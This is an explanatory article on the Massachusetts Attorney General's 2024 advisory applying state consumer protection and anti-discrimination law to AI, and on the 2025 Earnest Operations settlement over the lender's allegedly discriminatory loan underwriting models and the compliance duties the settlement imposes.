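# The Massachusetts Attorney General's AI advisory and the Earnest Operations settlement

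## The April 2024 advisory and the laws it applies to AI

On April 16, 2024, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell issued an advisory telling companies that develop, supply or use artificial intelligence (AI) that the state's existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to them. In July 2025, Campbell's office reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan lender, over the models and practices Earnest used to decide who got a loan and at what price. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

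### The state and federal laws

The advisory and the settlement both rest on older statutes, above all Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act. *Section 2* of that chapter makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce unlawful but defines neither adjective. It states the legislature's intent that courts be guided by how the Federal Trade Commission and the federal courts interpret the similar ban in the Federal Trade Commission Act. A company can be liable for deception even if it never meant to deceive anyone, a situation that MCLE's *Chapter 93A Rights and Remedies* (2022), a handbook for Massachusetts lawyers, covers.

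Section 2 also lets the Attorney General write regulations that interpret the ban, as long as they do not conflict with the federal readings. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office used that power in *940 CMR 3.00* (2014) to set general rules on advertising, warranties, repairs and many other subjects. These rules define "product" broadly enough to include services and intangible goods, and therefore software.

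The advisory applies two other state laws to AI. Chapter 151B, the anti-discrimination law, covers employment, housing and some kinds of credit. Chapter 93H covers data security and breach notification.

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in credit on grounds that include race, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, also require lenders to send rejected applicants an adverse action notice that gives the specific reasons for the refusal.

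Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It includes deliberately using a proxy, as when a lender avoids certain zip codes in order to avoid Black borrowers. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, and it can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. For example, a lender's minimum income requirement has a disparate impact if it excludes many more women than men, even though it applies to everyone. Whether that is illegal depends on the statute and, usually, on how good the lender's business reason is. Disparate impact matters for AI because a model can produce it even when race and sex are not among its inputs. A 2026 amendment of Regulation B also concerns disparate impact.

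### How the Attorney General enforces Chapter 93A

An Attorney General who believes a company has broken Chapter 93A can investigate before going to court. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 6* lets the office take testimony under oath, examine documents and summon people who know about those documents. The company gets at least ten days' notice, which must name the suspected violation, and it can ask a court to narrow the demand or set it aside. The office must keep what it collects confidential, except in papers it files in court, unless the company consents or a court orders otherwise. As a result, outsiders know Earnest's internal records mainly through the office's description of them in a court filing.

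The next step is a lawsuit, which the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4* allows when the Attorney General has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law, or is about to, and that a case would serve the public interest. The office must first give the company five days' notice and a chance to confer, unless it seeks an emergency order. A court can order the company to stop and to repay people who lost money. If the company "knew or should have known" that it was breaking the law, the court can also impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, plus the costs of the investigation and the suit. The office repeated that phrase at the end of every group of allegations against Earnest. The $2.5 million settlement equals the maximum penalty for 500 violations. A company that later disobeys an injunction or order faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each breach.

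The office settled with Earnest through an assurance of discontinuance, which the Attorney General can accept under Chapter 93A instead of suing. The assurance is filed in Suffolk County superior court in Boston. Under Section 5 of the chapter, it can include payments for the cost of the investigation or for restitution to buyers. The Attorney General can reopen the matter at any time in the public interest.

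Breaking an assurance has a different consequence from breaking a court order. If the Attorney General brings a new case, evidence that the company broke its assurance is prima facie evidence that it violated section 2, which proves the violation unless the company can rebut it. Section 5 sets no fixed penalty for breaking the assurance. A company can therefore settle without admitting anything, as Earnest did, but be in a much weaker position if it later breaks the assurance.

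### The definition of AI and the "black box" argument

The *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection … Laws to Artificial Intelligence* is four pages long. In it, Campbell's office acknowledged that "AI" has no settled definition and adopted the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The order defines AI as any machine-based system that works toward objectives people have set and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. The office also used the order's definition of generative AI.

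President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this did not affect the advisory's definition because the office had copied the order's wording into a footnote. The Earnest settlement uses very similar language. The office defined "AI" broadly, as shorthand for both artificial intelligence and "algorithmic decision-making systems," so the advisory covers a fairly simple formula for scoring loan applications as well as a chatbot.

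After some praise for AI and the state's research universities, the office argued that companies often use AI where consumers cannot see it, and in so many settings that people cannot meaningfully opt out. It said consumers also lack the skill and opportunity to "challenge, avoid or test" a system that makes decisions about them. According to the office, suppliers promise that their products are accurate, fair and fit for their purpose, while also calling them a "black box" whose workings they cannot fully explain. The office said suppliers keep selling these products despite knowing about the shortfalls and the harm that may follow.

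The claimed opacity of AI systems matters legally. Under federal law, whether a practice is unfair depends partly on whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury, and Chapter 93A directs Massachusetts courts to that body of law. The office also quoted *American Shooting Sports Council v. Attorney General*, a 1999 decision on handgun regulations by the state's highest court. The court said that a product's failure to meet basic standards is particularly unfair or deceptive when the average user cannot detect the danger or when adequate disclosures or warnings cannot avoid it. AI systems fit that description fairly well if they are as opaque as their makers claim. On this reasoning, a supplier who argues that nobody understands its model strengthens the case for unfairness. The office therefore concluded that the "novelty, complexity and claimed inscrutability" of AI do not put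 it beyond Chapter 93A.

### The practices on the office's list

The office then listed six practices that it considers unfair or deceptive, each with the regulation behind it and most with an example.

| Practice | Regulation | The office's example |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely advertising the quality, value or usability of an AI system | 940 CMR 3.02(2) | Claiming a function that the system does not have |
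| Supplying a system that is defective, unusable or impractical for the advertised purpose | 940 CMR 3.02(4)(d) | None, only the 1999 decision |
| Misrepresenting a system's reliability, performance, safety or condition | 940 CMR 3.05(1) | Calling a system fully automated when people do some of the work; claiming without tests that it is as accurate as a human or free from bias |
| Selling or using a system in breach of warranty | 940 CMR 3.01 and 3.08(2) | A system robust enough for a test environment but not for the real world |
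| Faking audio or video of a person to draw someone into a deal or obtain personal information | 940 CMR 3.05(1) | Deepfakes, voice cloning and chatbots that people use for fraud |
| Breaking Massachusetts laws that protect public health, safety or welfare | 940 CMR 3.16(3) | None |

Of these, misrepresentation has the strongest support in the regulations. Rule 3.05(1) bans product claims that tend to deceive buyers in a material respect, including by leaving out relevant information, and the office's examples are ordinary applications of it. Besides the two in the table, they include untested claims that a system outperforms people, works better than products without AI, resists malicious use or complies with the law.

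The entry on warranties also follows from the text of the rules, which recognize an implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. A second implied promise, that the goods suit a buyer's particular purpose, applies when the seller has reason to know of that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment.

The entry on defective systems is less well supported. Rule 3.02(4) concerns bait and switch, which means advertising one product in order to sell another. Paragraph (d) mentions delivery of a defective product only as one sign that the first sale was not in good faith. The office turned this into a general obligation on suppliers to ensure that an AI system performs as intended. The regulation does not state that obligation, though a court might well find it in Chapter 93A itself or in warranty law.

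Most of the list is about selling AI. A lender that builds a scoring model only for its own use has no buyer to mislead about it. The last entry matters most to such a lender because it brings in other laws.

### How other laws become part of Chapter 93A

Under 940 CMR 3.16, as reproduced in Justia's *Code of Massachusetts Regulations*, violations of certain other laws also violate Chapter 93A. Paragraph (3) covers acts that fail to comply with state or local laws that protect the public's health, safety or welfare and are meant to protect the state's consumers. Paragraph (4) covers violations of the FTC Act, the federal Consumer Credit Protection Act and other federal consumer protection statutes.

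The advisory cites paragraph (4) mainly to point out that the FTC already treats misleading claims about AI, and the sale or use of AI that harms consumers, as violations of the FTC Act. For lending, the paragraph's reference to the Consumer Credit Protection Act is more useful because ECOA is part of that act. A lender that violates ECOA can therefore face a claim and state remedies under Chapter 93A. The office used this route against Earnest.

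However, a violation of another law does not automatically violate Chapter 93A. In *Klairmont*, which arose from an accident on a bar's stairway, the state's highest court considered whether breaches of the building code also violated Chapter 93A. It found that they did, but called the case exceptional and wrote that "very few" such breaches would, as the law firm Sugarman Rogers reported in *Massachusetts Court Rules on Regulatory Violations and Chapter 93A*. This limit probably applies less strongly to laws on credit and discrimination, which are closer to consumer protection than a building code is. The advisory states only that a violation of Chapter 151B or federal consumer law "may" be an unfair and deceptive practice.

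### Discrimination, data security and reasons for refusal

The office read Chapter 151B as banning AI systems that discriminate against residents on the basis of a protected characteristic. It considered a result discriminatory if it had "the purpose or effect" of disadvantaging a person or group on that basis. "Purpose" covers disparate treatment and "effect" covers disparate impact. For disparate impact, the advisory relied on *Lopez v. Commonwealth*, a 2012 case in which minority police officers challenged a promotion exam. The state's highest court held that section 4 of Chapter 151B reaches practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation."

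*Lopez* was about employment, and Chapter 151B treats credit differently. In the version of section 4 printed in the Massachusetts Legislature's *General Laws* (2013), the general clause on credit forbids lenders to refuse applicants because of sex, gender identity, marital status, age or sexual orientation, but not race. A summary by the state's anti-discrimination commission, MCAD (2013), also lists race under mortgage lending but not under other credit. Under that text, a Black applicant who was refused a student loan would have had difficulty using Chapter 151B, whatever the advisory's general language suggests. This may be why the office based its race discrimination claim against Earnest on ECOA and Chapter 93A.

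Massachusetts had legislated on scoring formulas well before the advisory. The same credit clause permits "empirically derived credit systems" that consider age, as long as they are based on statistically sound data and do not count an age of 62 or more against the applicant.

The advisory covers data security briefly. Developers, suppliers and users must safeguard the personal information that their AI systems use, following the standards in 201 CMR 17.00, and must give notice of breaches as Chapter 93H requires. *Section 6* of Chapter 93H expressly lets the Attorney General sue under Chapter 93A, so the link to consumer protection law does not depend on 940 CMR 3.16. In a 2022 *Assurance of Discontinuance* with TradeSource, the Attorney General's Office alleged that poor compliance with the data security rules, which came to light after a security incident in 2020, violated Chapter 93A.

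State attorneys general can also enforce certain federal laws, and the office gave ECOA's rule on adverse action notices as its example. A lender that uses an AI model must still tell a rejected applicant the accurate and specific reasons for the decision. The black box argument doesn't work here either, because a lender that cannot find out why its model rejected someone cannot write a lawful notice.

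For this the office cited Circular 2023-03 of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, as one of 67 guidance documents listed in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" while it reviewed its guidance, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which publishes manuals for consumer lawyers, noted in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the bureau had not questioned the content of any of the documents. In a separate article, NCLC (2025) explained how lawyers could still use them in litigation.

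The withdrawal of the circular removed an interpretation but did not change the duty under ECOA and Regulation B. Two months later, in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office cited the statute and the regulation in its allegations about Earnest's notices and did not mention the circular.

### The advisory's legal status and reception

The advisory is guidance. Campbell did not use her power under section 2 to write a new regulation on AI, so the advisory creates no new duties, and a court could read any of the underlying laws differently. It also sets no standard for testing or auditing, such as how often a lender must check a model for disparate impact, how large a gap between groups is too large, or whether an outsider must do the checking. The closest it comes is its warning against "untested and unverified" claims, which gives companies a reason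 to test before making claims about their AI but does not require testing by companies that make none.

In a footnote, the office wrote that it expected to amend or expand the list of practices as AI and the law changed. There is little sign that it has done so. Its July 2025 press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), referred to the April 2024 advisory and mentioned no revision.

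Law firms noticed the advisory mainly because it came first. Orrick's *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024) said it was the first time a state attorney general had given businesses guidance on using AI in that state, and Pierce Atwood's *Massachusetts Attorney General Clarifies Position on Artificial Intelligence* also called Campbell the first in the country to do so. Sheppard Mullin's *Massachusetts AG Says Consumer Protection, Civil Rights, And Data Privacy Laws Apply* (2024), also carried by the National Law Review, found "not much surprising here" because the White House and the FTC had already raised many of the same issues, but the firm thought it helpful to have the state laws spelled out.

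That seems a fair judgment of the text. For companies, Campbell's accompanying statement was perhaps more important. *Massachusetts AG Issues Advisory on Artificial Intelligence*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quotes her as saying that "my office intends to enforce these laws accordingly."

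## Earnest's lending from 2014 and the Attorney General's allegations

Earnest, a Delaware company founded in 2013, lends mainly to students and graduates. It offered personal loans from 2014 to 2020. In 2015 it launched student loan refinancing, which replaces a graduate's existing student loans with a new one. In 2019 it added student loan origination, meaning new loans to pay for college.

In the assurance of discontinuance, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office made five groups of allegations about how Earnest chose its borrowers and set their rates. Earnest denied all of them and denied breaking Massachusetts or federal law. According to the assurance, which both sides signed, Earnest settled to "avoid the uncertainty of litigation." The office credited Earnest with cooperating throughout the investigation.

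### The underwriting process

According to the office, Earnest's automated underwriting generally had three stages, called "prescreen decline," "quick decline" and "risk score." At the prescreen and quick decline stages, Earnest applied knockout rules, thresholds that an applicant had to meet to be eligible for a loan. Its models, which changed over the years, also produced a score for the applicant, which came with a recommendation on whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

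The settlement calls these programs "Artificial Intelligence Models," but the refinancing model was at first a scorecard simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. People at Earnest picked the variables they thought would predict default and decided how many points each was worth.

### Overrides without a policy

The office alleged that until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model on both approval and price. Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or credit committee to approve any exception, but in practice underwriters decided for themselves. They had no written policy on when to make an exception and no standard way of recording one. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but gave no guidance on how to balance them.

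Underwriters based some of their judgments on a theory that certain careers, degrees and jobs predict a high future income. For example, an underwriter could give better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score pointed to a higher rate. A single manual adjustment could move an application above or below the approval threshold, and in some instances two applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. In internal messages, employees discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that underwriters were misapplying adjustments.

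The office called this unfair or deceptive under Chapter 93A. It did not allege that the overrides favored one racial group over another. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that has monitored another lender's models, explains that analysts reviewing discretionary decisions compare applicants with similar credit to see whether legitimate factors account for the differences. The lack of records showing which decisions were exceptions, and why, would have made that comparison difficult.

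### The Cohort Default Rate

Until September 13, 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate as a weighted input to the final score. The US Department of Education calculates this rate for each school as the share of its former students with federal loans who default within a set period after they start repaying. Earnest turned the rate into a subscore, so applicants gained or lost points according to how other people from their school had repaid.

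Such a rule can produce a disparate impact even though it is the same for everyone. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 60 points. Every applicant has 55 points from finances, and any further points depend on the applicant's school.

| | Low-default school | High-default school |
|---|---|---|
| Points from finances | 55 | 55 |
| Points from school | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 65 | 57 |
| Decision | Approved | Refused |

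Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply, and 50 of the Black applicants but only 20 of the White applicants attended high-default schools. The lender approves 50% of the Black applicants and 80% of the White applicants. The adverse impact ratio is the Black approval rate divided by the White approval rate, which here is 0.625. A ratio of 1 would mean equal approval rates. The lender's scoring formula doesn't use race and all the applicants have identical finances, so the school points account for the whole gap in approval rates.

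The size of the gap depends heavily on the weights. If a high-default school added 6 points instead of 2, its graduates would reach 61 and everyone would get a loan. At Earnest, though, a higher score also meant a better rate, so the lost points could still cost a borrower money.

A gap like this does not settle whether the lender broke the law. Under the usual test, as Relman Colfax describes it, the next questions are whether the variable serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Earnest might have had good answers to both, but it never had to give them in court.

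The office alleged that the school variable "resulted in" disparate impact in both approval rates and loan terms, with Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than White applicants. It added that Earnest violated ECOA each time it used the variable, which matters because Chapter 93A penalties apply per violation. This is the most definite claim of discriminatory harm in the case, but the office published no figures to support it. The assurance contains no approval rates by race, subscore weights, estimate of extra interest paid, or count of the people affected by this or any other practice. The confidentiality rules for Chapter 93A investigations may explain some of these omissions.

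It is also unclear how the office knew applicants' race, since federal law generally bars lenders from recording it for student loans. The office may have estimated it from surnames and addresses, as analysts often do.

### Warnings before Earnest used the variable

The CFPB's *Private Student Loans* (2012) had already raised this problem when it examined how private lenders used the Cohort Default Rate, which Congress had designed for another purpose. The Department of Education excludes schools from federal loan programs only if their rate is above 25% in each of the three most recent periods or above 40% in the latest. Under the rates published in 2011, it excluded five schools. Most of the private lenders in the CFPB's sample refused to lend at schools with rates above a cutoff of 6% to 8%. A few put the rate into a scorecard that determined both approval and price, much as Earnest later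 did.

The CFPB then compared schools' default rates with their enrollment by race and ethnicity. In the 2008–2009 academic year, about 41% of Black students and 37% of Hispanic students attended schools with default rates of 10% or more, compared with 26% of White students. The CFPB concluded that lenders' use of these rates might reduce minority students' access to credit and raise their costs, and that lenders should have evidence of a legitimate business need for using them. But it had no data on individual applications, so it could not conclude that any lender had caused a disparate impact. It also cautioned that the correlation did not imply a causal link between a school's minority enrollment and its students' repayment of federal loans.

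In May 2014, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, went further and took action against Sallie Mae Bank and Navient Solutions, according to *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a 2020 review by a group of U.S. senators. The FDIC had found that the companies' use of the rate in pricing private student loans violated ECOA. Earnest launched its refinancing product in 2015. The office's claim that Earnest "knew or should have known" it was breaking the law is therefore fairly strong for this variable, although the office did not cite either warning in its allegations.

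### The green card rule

Until June 30, 2023, Earnest automatically refused anyone who did not have at least a green card, which gives a non-citizen permanent residence in the United States. It applied this knockout rule at the prescreen stage, before applicants submitted a full application and without assessing their ability to repay. The office alleged that Earnest had refused Massachusetts applicants on this ground for all three of its products.

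The discrimination claim is weaker here. The office alleged that the rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" on the basis of national origin. ECOA protects national origin but does not list immigration status, so the office needed a link between the two. There is an obvious one, since people without green cards were mostly born abroad. But the office did not allege that the refusals had fallen more heavily on people of any particular origin, whereas it had alleged a racial disparity from the school variable. Because the usual disparate impact test starts with a measured difference in outcomes, a court might well have asked for more. The office also alleged that the rule was an unfair and deceptive practice under Chapter 93A.

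In the settlement announcement from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Campbell summarized the case by saying that Earnest had "unfairly put historically marginalized student borrowers at risk" of being refused loans or offered unfavorable terms.

Earnest dropped the green card rule more than nine months before the April 2024 advisory, and the other practices for which the office gave an end date had stopped years earlier. The office gave no end dates for the problems it alleged with refusal notices and testing. It believed the law it was applying had been the same all along, which was also its position in the advisory.

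### Reasons from a drop-down menu

When Earnest's employees turned down an applicant manually, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and those reasons went into the adverse action notice. The office alleged that various versions of the menu left out some or all of the educational variables, even though the refinancing and origination models used inputs such as the Cohort Default Rate, school rank and degree type. An employee who could not find the real reason picked another one.

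A graduate whose school lowered her score enough to change the decision might read in her notice that the problem was her income or credit history, and spend a year trying to fix the wrong thing. The office said that inaccurate notices prevented people from understanding their creditworthiness. It alleged violations of both ECOA's notice rules and Chapter 93A.

Earnest introduced a model to generate the reasons for denial, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. When it failed, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application without being able to see how that model had reached its result. This is the allegation closest to the "black box" problem in the advisory.

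### Missing tests and copied decisions

Finally, the office alleged that Earnest did not test its models, or the effect of certain inputs, for disparate impact. It said Earnest also did not test its judgmental underwriting by reviewing individual loan decisions, a practice called transactional testing. One of Earnest's policies required the compliance officer to receive written certification that any new underwriting criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but according to the office, the officer never received any.

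The office treated these failures as violations of Chapter 93A in their own right. It argued that Earnest had mentioned its underwriting technology in advertisements, and that consumers reasonably expected a company to use such technology lawfully and with adequate safeguards. This theory goes further than the advisory did. It is probably the most ambitious part of the case, because it means a lender can break the law by not checking its models, even if no one shows that the models caused harm.

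The office also alleged that Earnest designed its 2019 origination model, "in part or in whole," to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, but it did not describe the method. A common approach is to train a model on past applications, adjusting it until its results match the decision made on each one. This trains the model to predict the old underwriting decisions rather than who will repay. If underwriters had favored people with jobs at top law firms, or the old scorecard had marked down graduates of certain schools, the new model could reproduce those preferences even if no one wrote them in as rules. Earnest may have had a practical reason to work this way, since a new product has no repayment history.

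Earnest removed the Cohort Default Rate from its refinancing model in 2017, and underwriters had broad discretion only until 2018. But a model built on decisions from those years could carry the effects of both into loans from 2019 onward. The office did not specify which decisions Earnest used, so it is unclear whether this happened.

### The 2020 test of Upstart and Earnest's answers to senators

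School data had become a political issue by then because of another company, Upstart, an online platform with a model that banks use to make loans. *Educational Redlining* (2020), by the Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit advocacy group, reported a test of Upstart's public rate tool. The Center requested quotes for fictional applicants who were supposed to be identical except for their college. Each was a 24-year-old analyst in New York City with a $50,000 salary and $5,000 in savings who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt.

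For a graduate of New York University (NYU), Upstart quoted an annual percentage rate of 16.34% on a five-year loan, for a total cost of $42,288. For a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, the rate was 21.29% and the total cost was $45,785, about $3,500 more. On a three-year loan, the difference was under $600.

Upstart rejected the findings. In *Upstart's Commitment to Fair Lending*, co-founder Paul Gu said the test was one person applying 26 times over two and a half months, during which that person's credit report changed. He also accused the Center of selecting the three results that best suited its argument. In Bloomberg's *Lender Disputes Accusations of Discrimination Based on College*, the company said its underwriting model also changed during the test. These objections are serious because the comparison depends on holding everything except the school constant,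 and they make the $3,500 figure an unreliable measure of how much the school mattered.

They do not show that the school was irrelevant. Upstart told the senators that it grouped schools mainly by the average test scores of incoming students. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), writing for the Center, recreated the groups and found that only two of the 53 historically Black colleges with published scores were in the top half. Gu replied to the original report that Upstart's model approved 46% more graduates of schools like Howard than a traditional model would, at rates 18% lower. Both sides could be right, because Howard graduates can fare better under a model like Upstart's than under older methods and still be charged more than NYU graduates.

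Relman Colfax later monitored Upstart's lending under an arrangement with the company and its critics. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024) reported that Relman Colfax found no disparities in pricing but found disparities in approvals for Black applicants.

The senators' 2020 review covered Earnest and four other lenders, along with a credit scoring company, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Warren, and Harris Call On CFPB To Protect Borrowers from Discrimination* (2020). The finding about judging applicants by their school concerned only Upstart. In a letter of March 5, 2020, which the Senate review reproduces, Earnest said that its main refinancing model used only one piece of educational data, the type of degree, and did not consider the school or major. That fits the office's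 account that Earnest had removed the Cohort Default Rate in 2017.

The letter also stated that applicants had to be citizens or eligible permanent residents. The senators did not object to this requirement in their review, but the Massachusetts office called it unlawful five years later.

Earnest told the senators that its compliance team used transactional testing to look for discrimination in underwriting, including in judgmental credit decisions. But the Attorney General's office alleged that Earnest did no such testing of judgmental underwriting. The office gave no dates, so the two may have been describing different periods.

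Earnest also gave the senators figures for its main refinancing product from April 2019 through January 2020:

| School attended | Approval rate | Median interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| School with significant minority enrollment | 64.2% | 4.91% |
| Other schools | 73.5% | 4.83% |
| Community college | 48.0% | 5.21% |
| Schools other than community colleges | 73.9% | 4.83% |

The approval rate for applicants from schools with significant minority enrollment was about 87% of the rate for applicants from other schools. Earnest attributed the differences to applicants' incomes and credit profiles. That may be correct, but it would not end a disparate impact inquiry. Relman Colfax warns that adjusting for such criteria when testing a fully automated model can hide the disparities the test is meant to find, because it assumes that the criteria are justified and that no fairer alternative exists.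 The figures also group applicants by school, not race, and date from after Earnest stopped using the Cohort Default Rate, so they can neither confirm nor refute the office's claim about that variable.

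## What the July 2025 settlement requires of Earnest

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to Massachusetts and to change how it builds, tests and documents its lending decisions. A few terms ban particular practices, but most require Earnest to set up its own system for catching discrimination and to report on it to the Attorney General's office.

### The payment

Earnest had to pay the money within 30 days of the assurance's filing in court. Campbell can spend it at her "sole discretion" for any lawful purpose. Her office listed payments to consumers as one option, along with the state's General Fund, a fund for local consumer aid and programs to protect residents. Borrowers whom Earnest refused or overcharged may therefore get compensation, but the assurance doesn't entitle them to it. Earnest also does not have to reconsider old applications or lower the rates on existing loans.

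The $2.5 million payment is less than 0.2% of the roughly $1.4 billion that Earnest's parent, the student loan company Navient, lent in 2024. Navient's general counsel gave a group of senators the figures behind that total (Sheldon, 2025). The company refinanced the debts of 15,283 borrowers, at an average of $67,657 each, and made new loans to 13,242 students, at an average of $27,639. But the case concerned only Massachusetts, which has about 2% of the US population. If the state also had 2% of the loans, the payment would equal roughly 9% of a year's lending there.

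### Which tools and decisions the terms cover

The assurance defines an "Artificial Intelligence Model" as "any algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest uses for automated decisions in underwriting, which includes pricing loans as well as approving them. Machine learning is only one example, so the terms would also cover a simpler formula, such as Earnest's original scorecard.

The definition covers only underwriting. It would not cover a model that chose who sees Earnest's advertisements, even though the office had investigated Earnest's targeted advertising. The terms apply to employees who use discretion to assess creditworthiness, but not to those who only verify an applicant's identity or income or check for fraud.

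### The governance system

Earnest must maintain a written system of fair lending testing, internal controls and risk assessments for its models. An internal oversight team runs the system, and its chairperson is responsible for the testing, the model inventory and data upkeep. Earnest's policies must also hold each unit accountable for documenting its decisions when developing a new model. Such records might have shown which past decisions Earnest used to build its 2019 origination model.

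Earnest must let anyone at the company report concerns about algorithmic bias to the oversight team without repercussions, and the team must have a process for responding. This might not have helped the employees who wrote internal messages about their worries over bias, because their concerns were about human underwriters.

The system has to reflect "applicable guidance and best practices" for managing AI risks, but the assurance names no standard. It also leaves open how independent a model's testers should be from the people who build it. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders handle this. Many lenders keep the two groups apart so that nobody building a model sees data on race, because seeing it might lead to a claim of disparate treatment. Some of those interviewed thought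 the separation made models harder to fix. One engineer described modelers who were told to change a model but not allowed to see the analysis showing what was wrong with it.

### Duties for models, rules, people and notices

The assurance then sets separate duties for each part of the lending process:

| Part of lending | Checks and safeguards | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriting models | Fair lending testing every year and after "trigger events"; changes to the models to keep them lawful | Inventory, at least yearly, of training algorithms, data, parameters, dates of use and test results; decision records for four years |
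| Knockout rules | Fair lending testing every year and after trigger events; a steward responsible for the work | Inventory of the features considered, thresholds, dates of use and test results |
| Human decisions | Training in fair lending law; yearly review; controls on overrides | Decision records for at least four years |
| Adverse action notices | Interpretable models; a way to validate every stated reason | No separate requirement |

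Earnest decides which trigger events require an extra test. The office wrote only that trigger events "may include" a new or updated model, credible complaints from employees, and changes in regulatory guidance or industry practice.

The four-year period is longer than the federal minimum. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of a decision, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*.

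Earnest must also keep data on each applicant's account: the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, the decision and the price. If the applicant took the loan, it must also keep the record of late payments and default. With this data, an analyst could run old applications through a revised model and see who would have received a different decision. The analyst could also check whether the original model's predictions came true, but only for people who got loans, because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

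The terms on human decisions are looser than the allegations might suggest. The office had accused Earnest of doing no transactional testing, but the assurance does not mention such testing and instead requires Earnest to "assess and monitor" its underwriters' decisions every year. Earnest must also have controls to ensure that overrides of a score or price are lawful, and must keep the records that its underwriters allegedly never kept. These duties apply only while Earnest uses human judgment in underwriting.

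Earnest must be able to validate each reason it gives in every adverse action notice, and each notice must accurately state the principal reasons for the refusal. Choosing reasons from a drop-down menu that omits the real one would not meet this requirement.

Earnest must also have "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting." This may be the assurance's most demanding technical requirement, because it covers the model that makes the decision as well as the wording of the notice. The office did not define "interpretable." In the strict sense, a person can follow an interpretable model's reasoning directly, as with a scorecard that assigns fixed points to each answer. Many lenders instead use a more complex model and a second program that estimates which inputs mattered most. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025), an article for the law firm Hudson Cook, describes the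 duty as using interpretable models "or systems" that can accurately identify the reasons for a denial. That reading might allow the second approach, but the text of the assurance fits the strict reading better.

### Banned inputs and practices

Four terms leave Earnest less discretion:

- No current or future model or process may use the Cohort Default Rate as an input.
- The same ban applies to school rank.
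- Earnest may not automatically reject all non-citizens without a green card before underwriting, and its models may not replicate that rule.
- Earnest may not ask consumers for access to a social media account as a step in applying for a loan.

The ban on the Cohort Default Rate probably changed little for Earnest, since it had dropped the variable in 2017. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a client alert from the law firm Paul Hastings, noted that concern about the variable had faded in recent years as lenders adjusted their practices. Earnest had also ended the green card rule by mid-2023, and the assurance requires it to stop "to the extent" that the rule is still in use.

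The bans on school data are narrow. Earnest can still use the type of degree, and it could use a measure that the office did not name, such as the average test scores of a school's students. That measure might produce a similar gap between racial groups, and detecting the gap would depend on the annual testing.

Earnest must let applicants without a green card reach full underwriting, but it does not have to approve any of them. The assurance does not specify how much their immigration status may count in underwriting. The social media ban is a little odd because the Attorney General's office made no allegation about social media.

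### The reporting timetable

The deadlines run from the day of filing, which the public documents do not give. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced the settlement on July 10, 2025, and the copy of the assurance on its website has blanks for the court's case number and the dates of signature. If the filing took place on the day of the announcement, these were the latest possible dates:

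| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 days from filing | August 9, 2025 |
| Review of compliance with ECOA, Regulation B and the assurance | 180 days from filing | January 6, 2026 |
| Correction of any problems | 90 days from the end of the review | April 6, 2026 |
| First written report to the office | 60 days from the end of the corrections | June 5, 2026 |

Earnest must then send the office annual reports for three more years, until about mid-2029. During that time, the office can request extra reports if it reasonably needs them. The assurance sets no end date for the testing duties or the bans, so they continue unless both sides agree in writing to change them or a court changes them. They would also bind a company that took over Earnest.

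Earnest's first report should therefore have reached the office by now, but no report appears to be public. The assurance does not require publication and applies Chapter 93A's confidentiality rules to what Earnest discloses under the settlement, so outsiders may never learn what the tests found. *Student Lending* (2026), a March review of the industry by the law firm Goodwin, described the settlement and mentioned no later developments.

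### How strict the terms are

Metrey called the reforms "sweeping" and advised other lenders to consider similar measures. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) also suggested that companies could learn from the governance terms. The terms are broad, but it is hard to say how much they will change Earnest's lending because the office did not specify what a fair lending test must measure.

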